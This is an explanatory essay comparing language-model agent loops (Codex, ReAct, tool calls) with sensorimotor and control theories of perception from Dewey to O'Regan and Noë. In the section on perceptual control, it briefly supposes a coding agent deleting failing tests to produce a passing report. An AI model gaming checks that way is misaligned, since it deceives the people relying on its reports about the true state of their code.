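# Sensorimotor coupling and the action-perception loop in language-model agents

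## What a language-model agent does, and what the sensorimotor view asks of an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model reads text describing a task and its current state, writes a command, receives the result, and writes the next command. Developers use such agents to write software, search the web, operate desktop applications and, with some design changes, move robot arms. The sensorimotor view is a much older family of ideas from philosophy, psychology and robotics. On this view, an agent is in ongoing two-way contact with its surroundings, in which its actions change what it senses and what it senses shapes what it does next. Language-model agents also act and take in the results, but in separate steps. How closely this matches the contact sensorimotor theorists describe depends partly on engineering details and partly on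 what exactly they require.

### One turn of the loop

Codex CLI is a program from OpenAI that edits software on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through it. The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The README is the file that introduces a software project to its readers. Codex sends the model this request at the end of a longer input, after general instructions, a list of available tools (for running shell commands, updating a written plan and searching the web), a note on file permissions and network access, and the name of the current folder.

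Software next converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The model takes in the sequence and produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. Here the output is a short passage of reasoning followed by a structured request to run the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. This request is a tool call, a piece of model output that the program around the model executes as a command. The command does not run until Codex reads the request and executes it. Codex then adds the reasoning, the request and the printed text to the end of the previous input and sends it all back to the model, which generates its next tokens from an input that now includes the README's contents.

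One such pass, in which the model receives an observation and generates an action, is called a turn. OpenAI's engineers use "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the model's closing reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. The program that assembles the input, executes the commands and decides when to call the model again is called the scaffold or, in much of the engineering literature, the harness.

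Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a tool call, which the developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, carries out. The developer's loop takes a few lines of code. It sends the model the request and a list of tools. If the reply stopped because the model called any tools, the loop runs them and sends everything back with the results attached. It repeats this until a reply stops for another reason, such as a finished answer, a refusal or a length limit.

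Two features of the model limit what this loop can do. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input, normally stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent does not learn from its mistakes as a practising pianist does. Codex also treats each request to the model as self-contained, so the input must contain everything the model has to go on, including its earlier reasoning and commands. If the agent behaves differently on its twentieth turn than on its first, the difference comes from the text added in between or from chance in the choice of tokens.

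The model's context window limits how much of this text can accumulate. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can handle. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated record with a shorter list of items, and the agent then works from this condensed version of what it did and saw.

### Where the pattern came from

The alternation of reasoning, command and result goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. Researchers had connected language models to web browsers and simulated households before that, mostly by having the model predict actions. Yao and Zhao's group, at Princeton and Google, let the model write free-form thoughts between actions as well. They describe the set-up formally. At step $t$ the agent has a context

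$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

the full record of its observations $o$ and actions $a$, and it picks its next action by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in that context. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language. An action in $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It leaves the environment untouched and brings back no observation; its only effect is to lengthen the context from which the next action will come. So the model's input can change for two quite different reasons, because the world has returned something or because the model has written something to itself.

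Their first test used a deliberately crude interface to Wikipedia with three commands: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, and finish with an answer. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, had fixed weights and only a few worked examples in its prompt. ReAct correctly judged 60.9% of the claims in FEVER, which are checked against Wikipedia, compared with 56.3% for a version that reasoned without acting and 58.9% for one that acted without writing thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, it scored 27.4%, slightly behind reasoning alone at 29.4%. When the group sorted a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. In 23% of ReAct's failures, the search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.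 In 47%, the reasoning itself went wrong, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

Researchers dispute why the method worked. Its largest gains came on interactive tasks, including a lead of 34 percentage points over trained systems in the text-based household game ALFWorld. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on that game to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupt it. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts improve planning. It is a weaker objection to the other half of the pattern, acting and observing, since an agent without the thoughts still issues commands and receives the results. Developers now also rely less on worked examples. Anthropic,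 for instance, reports having optimized its models on thousands of successful trajectories that use its standard tools.

### What engineers mean by an agent

Engineers mostly define an agent by the loop it runs. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But Willison also collected a much looser definition from OpenAI's press material, which does not mention a loop and counts any system that can work independently for a user as an agent.

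*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller definition. It defines an agent as a goal-directed closed-loop system that organizes five operations around a task: perceiving, maintaining state, reasoning and deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. The definition is functional, so it depends on what a system does, whatever the system is made of. It excludes a single call to a model, a fixed search system, and a script that runs the same way whatever happens. When the system uses a language model, the survey treats the model and the scaffold together as the agent. The model proposes a command, but the scaffold determines what the model sees, which commands can run, what the system stores and how it catches errors.

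In any comparison with animals, a claim about what "the agent" senses or controls may be true of the combined system but false of the language model inside it.

### The sensorimotor view

The engineers' definition requires that action and observation influence each other, and the sensorimotor tradition has stronger requirements for how they do so. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, gives the example of a blind person tapping through a cluttered room, who perceives it by touch, over time, through skilful probing. On Noë's account, the tapping is the perceiving, whereas a more conventional theory would treat it as a way to collect data for a perception that happens afterwards in the brain.

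*The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), by the American philosopher Dewey, is an early statement of the sensorimotor view. Psychologists of the 1890s commonly analysed behaviour as an arc from a stimulus through a central process to a motor response. For example, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, is burned, and pulls back. Dewey accepted this as a rough practical description but rejected it as psychology. He argued that the episode begins with an act of looking, in which movements of the eyes, head and body already determine what the child sees. Seeing then guides the reaching, while the reaching keeps the eyes on the candle. The burn completes this coordination and changes what a bright light means to the child from then on. Dewey wrote that "what we have is a circuit, not an arc", and complained that the arc theory reduces behaviour to "a series of jerks".

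Dewey still saw a use for the distinction between stimulus and response, which he thought arises when smooth activity breaks down. A child who has been burned by some bright things and found others good to eat has to work out which kind a light is before reaching for it, and only then do the sensation and the response become distinct. A turn of a language-model agent has the same three stages as the arc he criticized. Whether his criticism applies to the agent depends on whether these stages, strung together, form a circuit of the kind he described.

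The psychologist James Gibson, in books of 1966 and 1979, treated the senses as active systems for seeking information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) gives everyday examples: turning around brings other objects into view, moving a hand over a surface reveals its texture, and walking forward makes the visual image flow in a pattern that indicates one's direction. Gibson also held that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of possibilities for action, which he called affordances.

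Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named the programme enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that cognition is an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, which brings about a world that is meaningful to it, rather than the building of an inner picture of a world already given. In the same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for building robots without a central model of their environment, from many simple routines that each link sensing to movement. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can always sense it again.

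In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) then turned the general idea into a specific theory of seeing. They proposed that seeing is a way of exploring the environment, and that the experience of seeing occurs when an organism masters the sensorimotor contingencies of vision, the lawful ways its visual input changes as it moves.

### Four conditions

These writers do not share one definition of an agent, and several were writing about perception or experience. But their work together supports a four-part criterion.

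1. The loop is closed: the results of the agent's actions reach its senses and affect what it does next.
2. The agent has mastered the contingencies: it has practical knowledge of how its input changes with its own actions, and this knowledge shows in skilled use.
3. The exchange is timely and ongoing: responses take effect while the circumstances that called for them still hold, and contact does not lapse between one action and the next.
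4. The agent regulates the exchange itself: it governs when and how it engages with its surroundings, and by what standard an engagement goes well or badly.

A system can satisfy some of these conditions without the others. A thermostat continuously senses the warmth its own heater produces, yet few people would credit it with a skill. Two chess masters playing by post know very well what their moves will lead to, and each reply shapes the next move, but days pass between them. The board doesn't change in the meantime, so a late reply does no harm. The third condition therefore has two parts, timeliness and ongoing contact. Timeliness is relative to the pace of the surroundings, so a slow agent can be timely where events are slow. The demand for ongoing contact is harder to relax. Theorists who insist on it usually mean coupling, a relation in which the state of each of two systems affects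 how the other changes.

The fourth condition is the most contested, because "regulates" has stronger and weaker readings. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour as it acts from the question of whether its standards of success arise from the system itself or come from outside. Enactivists often ground such standards in self-maintenance. An organism has to keep itself going, so some encounters are good for it and others bad. On a weaker reading, an agent would meet the condition if it decided for itself where to look next and when it had seen enough. Control is divided in the Codex example. The model's output determines which command runs and, usually, when the work stops, the scaffold determines what the model sees and when the next call starts, and the user supplied the goal.

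Authors weigh the four conditions differently. A closed loop in pursuit of a goal is nearly enough to meet the engineers' definition. O'Regan and Noë put the most weight on mastery, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sensorimotor contingency theories in general hold that perception requires the ability to predict the sensory effects of one's own actions. Brooks cared most about prompt and continual contact with the world. Enactivists who follow Varela put self-regulation first.

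O'Regan and Noë also differ from stricter enactivists on what mastery can consist in. They deny that seeing consists in activating a detailed inner picture, but they accept that the brain abstracts laws from how input changes. Stricter enactivists are wary of any such inner store of knowledge. This difference matters a lot for a trained neural network, because its knowledge, whatever it amounts to, is stored in its weights before it starts the task.

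Rafiee and Sutton want artificial intelligence to take up enactive ideas, but they describe the strands of enactive thought they draw on as far from uniform. They caution that their comparisons between enactive theory and computer systems concern shared patterns of organization, which do not make the two equivalent. They also list embodiment as a separate requirement, because a body both enables and limits what an agent can do. Embodiment is not among the four conditions above, but it varies widely across three kinds of agent to which the conditions can be applied. An agent that works through text commands, such as Codex, reads printed output and writes instructions for a computer to execute. A computer-use agent, the kind Sager, Meyer and colleagues review in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026), operates software made for people, increasingly by processing images of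 the screen and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. In some robots, a vision-language-action model, developed from language models, maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction to motor commands.

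## Closed loops and the effects of one's own actions

A closed loop, the first of the four conditions, takes very little machinery. A heater with a thermostat works in a closed loop, because the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold, and the heat then changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. A heater that runs on a fixed timer works in an open loop, since nothing that happens in the room affects what it does.

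### Feedback in numbers

The simplest rule for closing a loop is to act in proportion to the gap between the wanted value and the sensed one:

$$u = K(r - y).$$

Here $y$ is the sensed value, $r$ the target value (the reference), $u$ the correction, and $K$ the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. Many household thermostats are cruder and only switch on and off. Suppose the room is at 14 °C, the target is 20 °C, and it is 10 °C outside. Every ten minutes, the controller warms the room by half the gap between its temperature and the target, so $K = 0.5$, while the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature.

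| Step | Sensed (°C) | Gap to 20 °C | Warming | Loss | New temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 16.60 |
| 2 | 16.60 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 17.64 |
| 3 | 17.64 | 2.36 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 18.06 |
| 4 | 18.06 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 18.22 |

The corrections shrink as the gap closes, and the room levels off at about 18.3 °C. It stops short of 20 °C because without a gap the heater would stop replacing the heat that leaks out.

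If the temperature outside then drops to 0 °C, this room cools to about 16.7 °C. A timer that warms a room by exactly 1 °C every ten minutes holds it at 20 °C while it is 10 °C outside, but after the same change in the weather, that room falls to 10 °C. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to base the engineering of language-model agents on cybernetics, the mid-century science of control. It gives the general rule that an open loop cannot correct itself, so disturbances add up without limit unless the thing it acts on is stable by itself. The timer's error stops at ten degrees because a room is stable in this sense.

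The sign of the correction matters too. A heater that ran harder as the room got hotter would also form a closed loop, but it would drive the temperature away from its target.

### Behaviour as the control of perception

William T. Powers built a general theory of behaviour on this relation, which he called perceptual control theory. He argued that behaviour controls perception, whereas psychologists had usually asked how perception controls behaviour. In his account, a control system varies its output by whatever amount keeps its sensed input steady. A driver on a gusty road moves the wheel constantly and irregularly to keep the view of the lane nearly unchanged, so someone who recorded only the hand movements would find little order in them. In an engineered loop, a user sets the reference from outside. Powers proposed that an organism's references come from within, with higher control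 loops setting them for lower ones. For example, the aim of getting home determines where the car should be on the road.

A control system can keep its measured value on target and still fail at its purpose. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the room goes cold while the sensed temperature stays at the set point. A coding agent that has to make a set of failing tests pass can fail in the same way. It adjusts its commands in response to each error message, aiming for a printed report that the tests pass. Deleting the tests might produce that report just as well as fixing the program would.

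A closed loop is better treated as necessary for agency than as sufficient for it. The thermostat has a closed loop and, in a thin sense, a goal, but if that made it a minimal agent, the term would also cover float valves in toilet cisterns and would no longer distinguish the systems people are curious about. The thermostat also cannot tell the effects of its own actions from other changes. Sunshine through the window and heat from its own heater both raise the reading, and it responds to both in the same way. This does no harm when only the reading matters, but it would be a serious handicap for an animal that moves about.

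### Telling one's own effects from the world's

When a person's eyes turn, the image moves across the retina much as it would if the room turned instead. The biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described this problem in 1950, using the term reafference for sensory change caused by an animal's own action and exafference for sensory change with an outside cause. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) explains that a sensor's reading depends on both the world and the body's position, so a change in the reading is ambiguous by itself.

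Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's solution was that the nervous system keeps a copy of the motor command and uses it to discount the change that the movement should bring. If $s$ is the sensed change and $\hat{s}(u)$ the change to be expected from the command $u$, then what is left for the outside world to account for is

$$e = s - \hat{s}(u).$$

When a person's eyes turn ten degrees to the right, the image shifts ten degrees to the left. The brain expects this shift because of the command it sent to the eye muscles, so $e$ is zero and the room appears to stand still. If the person instead closes one eye and presses gently on the outer corner of the other through the lid, the image shifts slightly. No command went to the eye muscles, so the expected shift is zero and the room seems to move.

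Physiologists call the copy of a motor command an efference copy or corollary discharge. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), the copy lets the brain filter out predictable sensory input caused by one's own actions, so that outside events stand out. It may also contribute to the sense of being in control, which requires inferring whether oneself or something else caused an outcome.

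Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, propose that much sensing in the first animals with nerves responded to the animal's own activity, whereas most accounts of early nervous systems start from outside events to which an animal must react. They survey how animals sense gravity, water flow and the state of their own bodies, in groups from sponges and comb jellies to animals with two-sided bodies. Even an animal that stays in one place can sense the effects of its own activity, because beating its cilia to draw in food makes a current that it can feel. They argue that such sensing mattered for the evolution of a bodily self, an organization that lets an animal sense and act as one unit.

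Reafference can occur without a command copy. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* points out that bacteria can use their own swimming to assess a chemical gradient, and bacteria have no neurons to carry a copy. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) uses a computer model of a simple body whose own activity interferes with its sensing, and disputes that predicting and subtracting the interference is the natural solution. So the lack of a command copy would not by itself show that a system confuses its own effects with outside events.

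### Three ways to run a language model

A language model can write a list of shell commands that a program then runs to the end without consulting the model again. If the second command fails because a folder does not exist, the third runs anyway. This is open-loop control. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid o_0)$, in which every action depends only on the first observation. The survey's examples include HuggingGPT, a system that plans its whole sequence of tasks from the user's request.

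An agent that reads each result before choosing its next command has a closed loop. Yao and colleagues' policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ covers the agent's half of it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also writes down the environment's half, which in the same notation, with $E$ for the environment's response, comes to

$$o_{t+1} \sim E(\cdot \mid c_t, a_t).$$

The action shapes the next observation, and the observation joins the context from which the next action comes.

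Many arrangements fall between these two. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik et al., 2025) defines the control horizon as the number of actions a system carries out before it plans again with updated information. Most of the robot planners it reviews replan either after every action or only when one fails. Coding agents also have a control horizon. An agent that puts five shell commands in a single tool call runs them without reacting to intermediate results, unless the commands contain their own checks.

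Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the model itself is open-loop and that the scaffold closes the loop, since the model has access only to what the scaffold puts into its context. That seems right, but their claim that the scaffold also provides adaptation and error recovery is harder to accept. A scaffold can deliver an error message, but the loop isn't functionally closed unless the model uses that message in choosing its next command. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* calls this failure feedback blindness, the tendency of language models to regenerate earlier plans without using tool results.

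### The model's loop through its own text

Even without tools, a language model has a kind of loop, since each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call this feedback "externalized" because the network keeps no memory between tokens other than the text. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They deny that language models are autonomous agents but grant that rereading its own output partly frees a model from merely reacting to its prompt.

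A model that only rereads its own output is arguably in a loop only with itself. It is like a thermostat that reads its own dial instead of the room's temperature, and so always registers the target temperature. A model without tools, asked what a certain file contains, can write plausible contents and then reason from them. Rereading will not expose the mistake, because nothing in the text came from the file. Yao and colleagues' model invented facts in this way when it reasoned without acting.

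The opposing argument is that text is outside the network once it is written. Sampling usually adds some randomness to the choice of each token, so the model may have to continue from text to which it had assigned a low probability. Similarly, when a person does long division on paper, a mistake in the second line affects everything below it. In both cases, someone else can also alter what has been written.

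*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models by altering their output as they wrote. While a model was answering a simple factual question, the software replaced every "the" it wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and generation continued from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials. After the swaps, each model's next tokens became less predictable to it than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (a unit of surprise). Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all judged replies stated that a word had been switched. Some gave a false explanation instead, including one in which the model claimed the intruding word as its own joke.

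Disturbances in the models' own text affect their behaviour, but the models almost never identify the source. The rise in surprise is weak evidence of detection, because Cetoli compared surprise at the tokens after a swap with the average for the clean answer, and nonsense makes any continuation harder to predict. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 72 billion parameters, and other language models did the judging.

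G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that a model in pretraining, the first stage in which it learns to predict text, never sees the consequences of its own outputs and so has no incentive to model them. Later training as an assistant changes this. They had five assistant models process answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by each other, and measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Every model was most certain when the text was its own. An untuned version of one of them showed no such difference, and the effect was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters. It is still unclear which cue the models respond to. It may be familiar style, the low surprise of each token, or something else.

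The loop through the model's own text is therefore closed, and outside input can change that text. But unless a tool result or a message from someone else enters, everything new in the text comes from the model, so rereading it cannot correct a false belief about a file.

### The log as a command copy

The log of past tool calls that the scaffold feeds back to the model closely resembles a command copy. The model can use the log to tell that a file exists because the model itself created it two turns earlier.

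The log does not contain the expected effect $\hat{s}(u)$, however. It records the command that deletes a folder, but not what a listing should show afterwards, so the model has to supply that itself. Researchers test separately whether models can do this. The log also omits side effects that the command did not print. If a file has changed without a direct edit by the agent, the log may not show whether a build command or a colleague changed it. This distinction matters when other people or programs work in the same environment, but not in a waiting environment, which changes only when the agent acts. When Codex condenses a long record, some of the commands may also be lost.

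An animal's command copy also travels inside the nervous system, apart from the senses, whereas an agent's log arrives in the same input as the results of its actions. The model can identify its own text by the labels that the scaffold attaches. If the scaffold rewrote the log, the model would have little other evidence of what it had done.

In small models the log can even work backwards. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on decisions where a particular call $a$ was bound to fail. The measure was

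$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o),$$

where $C$ is the context before the attempt and $o$ the error message. A positive $G$ means that the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. $G$ was negative for all six models. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the mere presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. In the thermostat's terms, the feedback has the wrong sign. An animal uses the copy to cancel the effects of a movement, while these models use it as a template for the next one. Having the scaffold describe the failure in place of the verbatim call removed 76% of the effect. The harm from the call's text shrank as the models got larger, so the result may not carry over to the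 much bigger models behind commercial agents.

There are signs of a closer counterpart inside the larger models. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply as if the model had written it, and the model later disowned the word as an accident. When they also inserted the concept of bread into the model's internal activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. G. and Lindsey got a matching result with Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to pick, for example, a food to write about, and then to report whether someone else had begun its answer. When they replaced its stored processing of the question with the processing of a question about haggis, it could disown an answer it had chosen freely. They induced such false reports in all eight subject areas they tried.

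In both experiments, the model's verdict depends on a trace from before the act, which plays roughly the role von Holst and Mittelstaedt gave to the command copy. But the trace concerns which words the model was going to write, and the experiments did not test the effects of those words on a file or a screen. G. and Lindsey say they do not know how well such self-recognition holds up when tool results and documents interrupt the model's own text, as they do on nearly every turn of an agent's work.

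## Sensorimotor contingencies and what it means to master them

To discount the effects of its own movements, a nervous system needs some ability to predict them. These effects follow laws. When a person walks towards a wall, the wall's image on the retina always grows, and when the person's head turns left, the scene always slides to the right across the field of view. O'Regan and Noë's theory calls these laws sensorimotor contingencies, where "contingency" means dependence, not chance. O'Regan and Noë consider knowing these effects part of seeing itself, whereas von Holst and Mittelstaedt had treated them as interference for the brain to subtract.

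### Laws of the eye and laws of the object

O'Regan and Noë's own illustration is a team of engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster scrambles the cables, and the dials and levers no longer match their labels. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and watching how the control panel changes. The brain is in a similar position, since nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye and not from the ear. What distinguishes seeing from hearing is how the input changes when the person moves. O’Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, list some of the differences:

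| Movement | Effect on seeing | Effect on hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Large change | None |
| Moving the eyes | The image shifts | None |
| Turning the head | The image flows | Timing and loudness differ between the ears |
| Walking forward | The image expands | Sound grows louder in both ears |

Some sensorimotor contingencies depend on how eyes and ears are built, and they hold whatever the person is looking at or listening to. Others depend on the object. A coin's outline narrows to an ellipse as the coin turns, and a jug's handle disappears and comes back as the jug turns. One patient who gained sight after being blind from birth was surprised that a round coin could change its shape so drastically. A person can also feel that the coin is round, but touch follows different laws, because a hand can close around the whole coin and works equally well in the dark.

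A straight line has a simple sensorimotor contingency. If the eye moves along a long line, the line's image falls on the same receptors, so the input stays the same. O’Regan and Noë point out that this would be true even if the optic nerve had been scrambled. If the eye moves off the line, the image bends. A perceiver could therefore recognize straightness from the effects of moving, without any straight line in the brain. O’Regan and Noë also identify the visual quality of a shape with all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. There are infinitely many of these distortions, but the brain can abstract a set of laws from them.

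### Mastery as practical knowledge

O'Regan and colleagues explain mastery with Myin's example of a soft sponge. On their account, to feel that the sponge is soft is to know, in a practical way, that it will yield if pressed, and to be using that knowledge now. The feeling does not come from a softness detector in the fingertips. They argue that this explains softness better than any description of a brain process could, because we can easily imagine the same brain process accompanying a feeling of hardness, but can hardly imagine exploring something soft in all the usual ways and feeling it as hard. This argument relies on what people can imagine, which is an unreliable guide, since people can also imagine heat without moving molecules.

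O'Regan and Noë credit even a guided missile with mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. When the missile turns left, its target's image shifts right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system adjusts to these changes and stays on the target. A faulty one receives the same changes through its camera but doesn't use them properly. Mastery also depends on purpose, since the same missile used as a fairground ride would need to lurch about in ways that would ruin a pursuit.

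The knowledge is practical because people who have it generally can't state it. Nobody can list the distortions a curved surface should undergo as the eyes travel over it. But when someone puts on glasses with a new prescription, the world seems to warp as the head moves, so the brain must have registered the old laws. Stating the laws does not bring mastery either, since an optician could work out the exact effect of the new lenses and would still have to get used to them.

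Perceiving requires exercising mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, not just having it, and visual awareness requires more. A driver deep in conversation steers around traffic with full mastery of the relevant contingencies but may never notice that the car ahead is red. O'Regan and Noë compare such a driver to an automatic pilot. To be aware of the colour, the driver must also use this mastery in thinking, planning or speaking.

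### Four things that "contingency" can mean

The retinal image of a line changes in the same way whatever moves the eye. A person feels the softness of a sponge only by squeezing it, and how they squeeze depends on what their fingers have just felt. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) argue in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* that the literature used the term "sensorimotor contingency" for both kinds of regularity and had hardly tried to define it. They distinguish four kinds of sensorimotor contingency.

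Their definitions use the sensor state $\mathbf{s}$, the motor command $\mathbf{m}$ and the agent's internal state $\mathbf{a}$, such as its neural activity. In a working agent, sensing affects the internal state, which determines the motor command, and the resulting movement changes what the agent senses.

The sensorimotor environment is what remains when one cuts the link from $\mathbf{a}$ to $\mathbf{m}$ and lets the motor command vary freely. It is the relation

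$$f(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{m}) = 0,$$

or, where one can solve it, $\mathbf{s} = g(\mathbf{m})$. Locally, the partial derivative $\partial \mathbf{s}/\partial \mathbf{m}$ describes it, the change in sensing for a small change in the command with everything else held constant. For the sponge, the relation includes the facts that pressure on the skin rises as the fingers close and vanishes when they are further apart than the sponge is wide. All agents with the same body in the same surroundings share a sensorimotor environment, whatever they do in it.

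The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths through these possibilities that the agent actually takes once the link is restored, over a range of starting points and conditions. The total derivative $d\mathbf{s}/d\mathbf{m}$ describes it locally. Here the command is no longer free, since it depends on the internal state and hence on what the agent has sensed. Suppose a person tends to squeeze until the sponge resists by a certain amount, let go until the pressure is slight, and squeeze again. This rhythm is part of the person's habitat, but nobody could deduce it from the sensorimotor environment, which limits what the person can do without determining what they will do.

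A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern within the habitat that contributes to a task. If the task is to tell soft sponges from hard ones, squeezing to a fixed resistance works because the fingers travel further into a soft sponge. Squeezing by a fixed distance also works because a hard sponge presses back harder. Lightly stroking the surface does not help, so it isn't a coordination for this task, however regularly the person does it. This definition also removes the need to credit the faulty missile with "a kind of ineffectual mastery", as O'Regan and Noë did. For Buhrmann and colleagues, the missile may fly in stable patterns, but these are not coordinations because they don't help it pursue its target.

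A sensorimotor strategy is an organization of coordinations that the agent regularly uses because it is preferable by some standard. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day might squeeze each one once, quickly, while someone who cares more about accuracy would squeeze each several times. The definition has no formula, and it requires a source of standards, which Buhrmann and colleagues deliberately leave open. That source could be evolution, self-maintenance or a mechanism for reaching goals.

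### The four kinds in a simulated agent

To test the definitions, Buhrmann and colleagues built a simple agent that moves left and right along a circular track, past bell-shaped bumps. It has one distance sensor, and its neural network receives only the rate at which the sensor's reading changes. One internal neuron, which also feeds back into itself, drives a motor neuron that sets the agent's velocity. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best performers over many rounds, tuned the network until the agent could approach the peaks of narrow bumps and move away from wide ones. Position and height do not indicate whether a bump is narrow or wide.

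The sensorimotor environment comes from the bump's shape and the agent's speed. If $G(p)$ is the height of the bump at position $p$ and $v$ is the agent's velocity, the signal is, up to scale,

$$s(p, v) = v\,G'(p),$$

the velocity times the slope. Moving right up the left side therefore gives the same signal as moving left up the right side. Doubling the width of a bump of a given height halves its steepest slope, so wide bumps give weaker signals. But a slow pass over a narrow bump can produce the same reading as a fast pass over a wide one. No single reading identifies the bump, and this relation alone can't explain how the agent does so.

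To determine the habitat, the researchers held the signal fixed at each possible value and calculated the velocity at which the agent would eventually settle. They found only two such velocities, about 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. For some signals, the agent could settle at either, depending on its internal state. Because neither velocity is zero, the agent cannot stop at a peak and can stay near one only if the changing signal keeps sending it back and forth.

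On a narrow bump, the agent's first run carries it far enough to be turned around, and it swings back and forth in a lopsided pattern that gradually closes in on the peak. On a wide bump, the first run carries it less far into the region that would turn it around, so it settles into one of the two velocities and leaves. Both patterns are coordinations because they are reliable and serve the task, but only the swinging is a lasting rhythm. This rhythm comes from the network and the agent's movement together. The network is always heading for one of its two settled states, and the agent's movement changes the signal before the network gets there. The model does not illustrate strategies, because the agent has no alternative methods to choose between.

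Buhrmann and colleagues conclude that nothing in the agent's network represents the contingencies it exploits. They suggest that mastery consists of tendencies, shaped by past experience, that steer the agent towards suitable actions. This bears on a dispute among philosophers over whether the theory needs a notion of knowledge. Daniel Hutto would drop that notion and keep only the activity. Tom Roberts thinks that only acquired knowledge can explain why people perceive the hidden back of an object as present. The simulated agent supports Hutto only a little, because it never has to deal with anything hidden. The evolutionary algorithm also fitted its network to the bumps beforehand, so one could say that it has acquired some knowledge of them, even if no part of the network represents a bump. Whether such fitting counts as acquired knowledge is a question that arises for any trained network.

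### What people see, and miss

O'Regan had argued since 1992 that people don't need a detailed inner picture of a scene, because the scene itself serves as an outside memory and they can retrieve any detail by moving their eyes. People feel they see everything at once because each detail is there when they look for it, much as a refrigerator light seems always on because it is on whenever anyone checks.

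If that is right, people should miss large changes in parts of a scene that they are not currently examining. Normally they notice such changes because a sudden change produces a local flicker that draws attention. Experiments on change blindness keep this flicker from drawing attention to the change. Observers look at pictures of natural scenes, knowing that something in them, such as the position or colour of a large object, keeps changing. At the moment of each change, a brief flicker covers the whole picture, or a few small splashes appear elsewhere in it, like mud on a windscreen. O’Regan and Noë report that many observers have great difficulty finding changes that are obvious to anyone who knows where they are. Eye-movement recordings showed that people often missed a change while looking straight at it. A change can also go unnoticed without any distraction if it is slow enough. O’Regan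 and colleagues illustrate this with a part of a picture that turns from red to blue over ten seconds.

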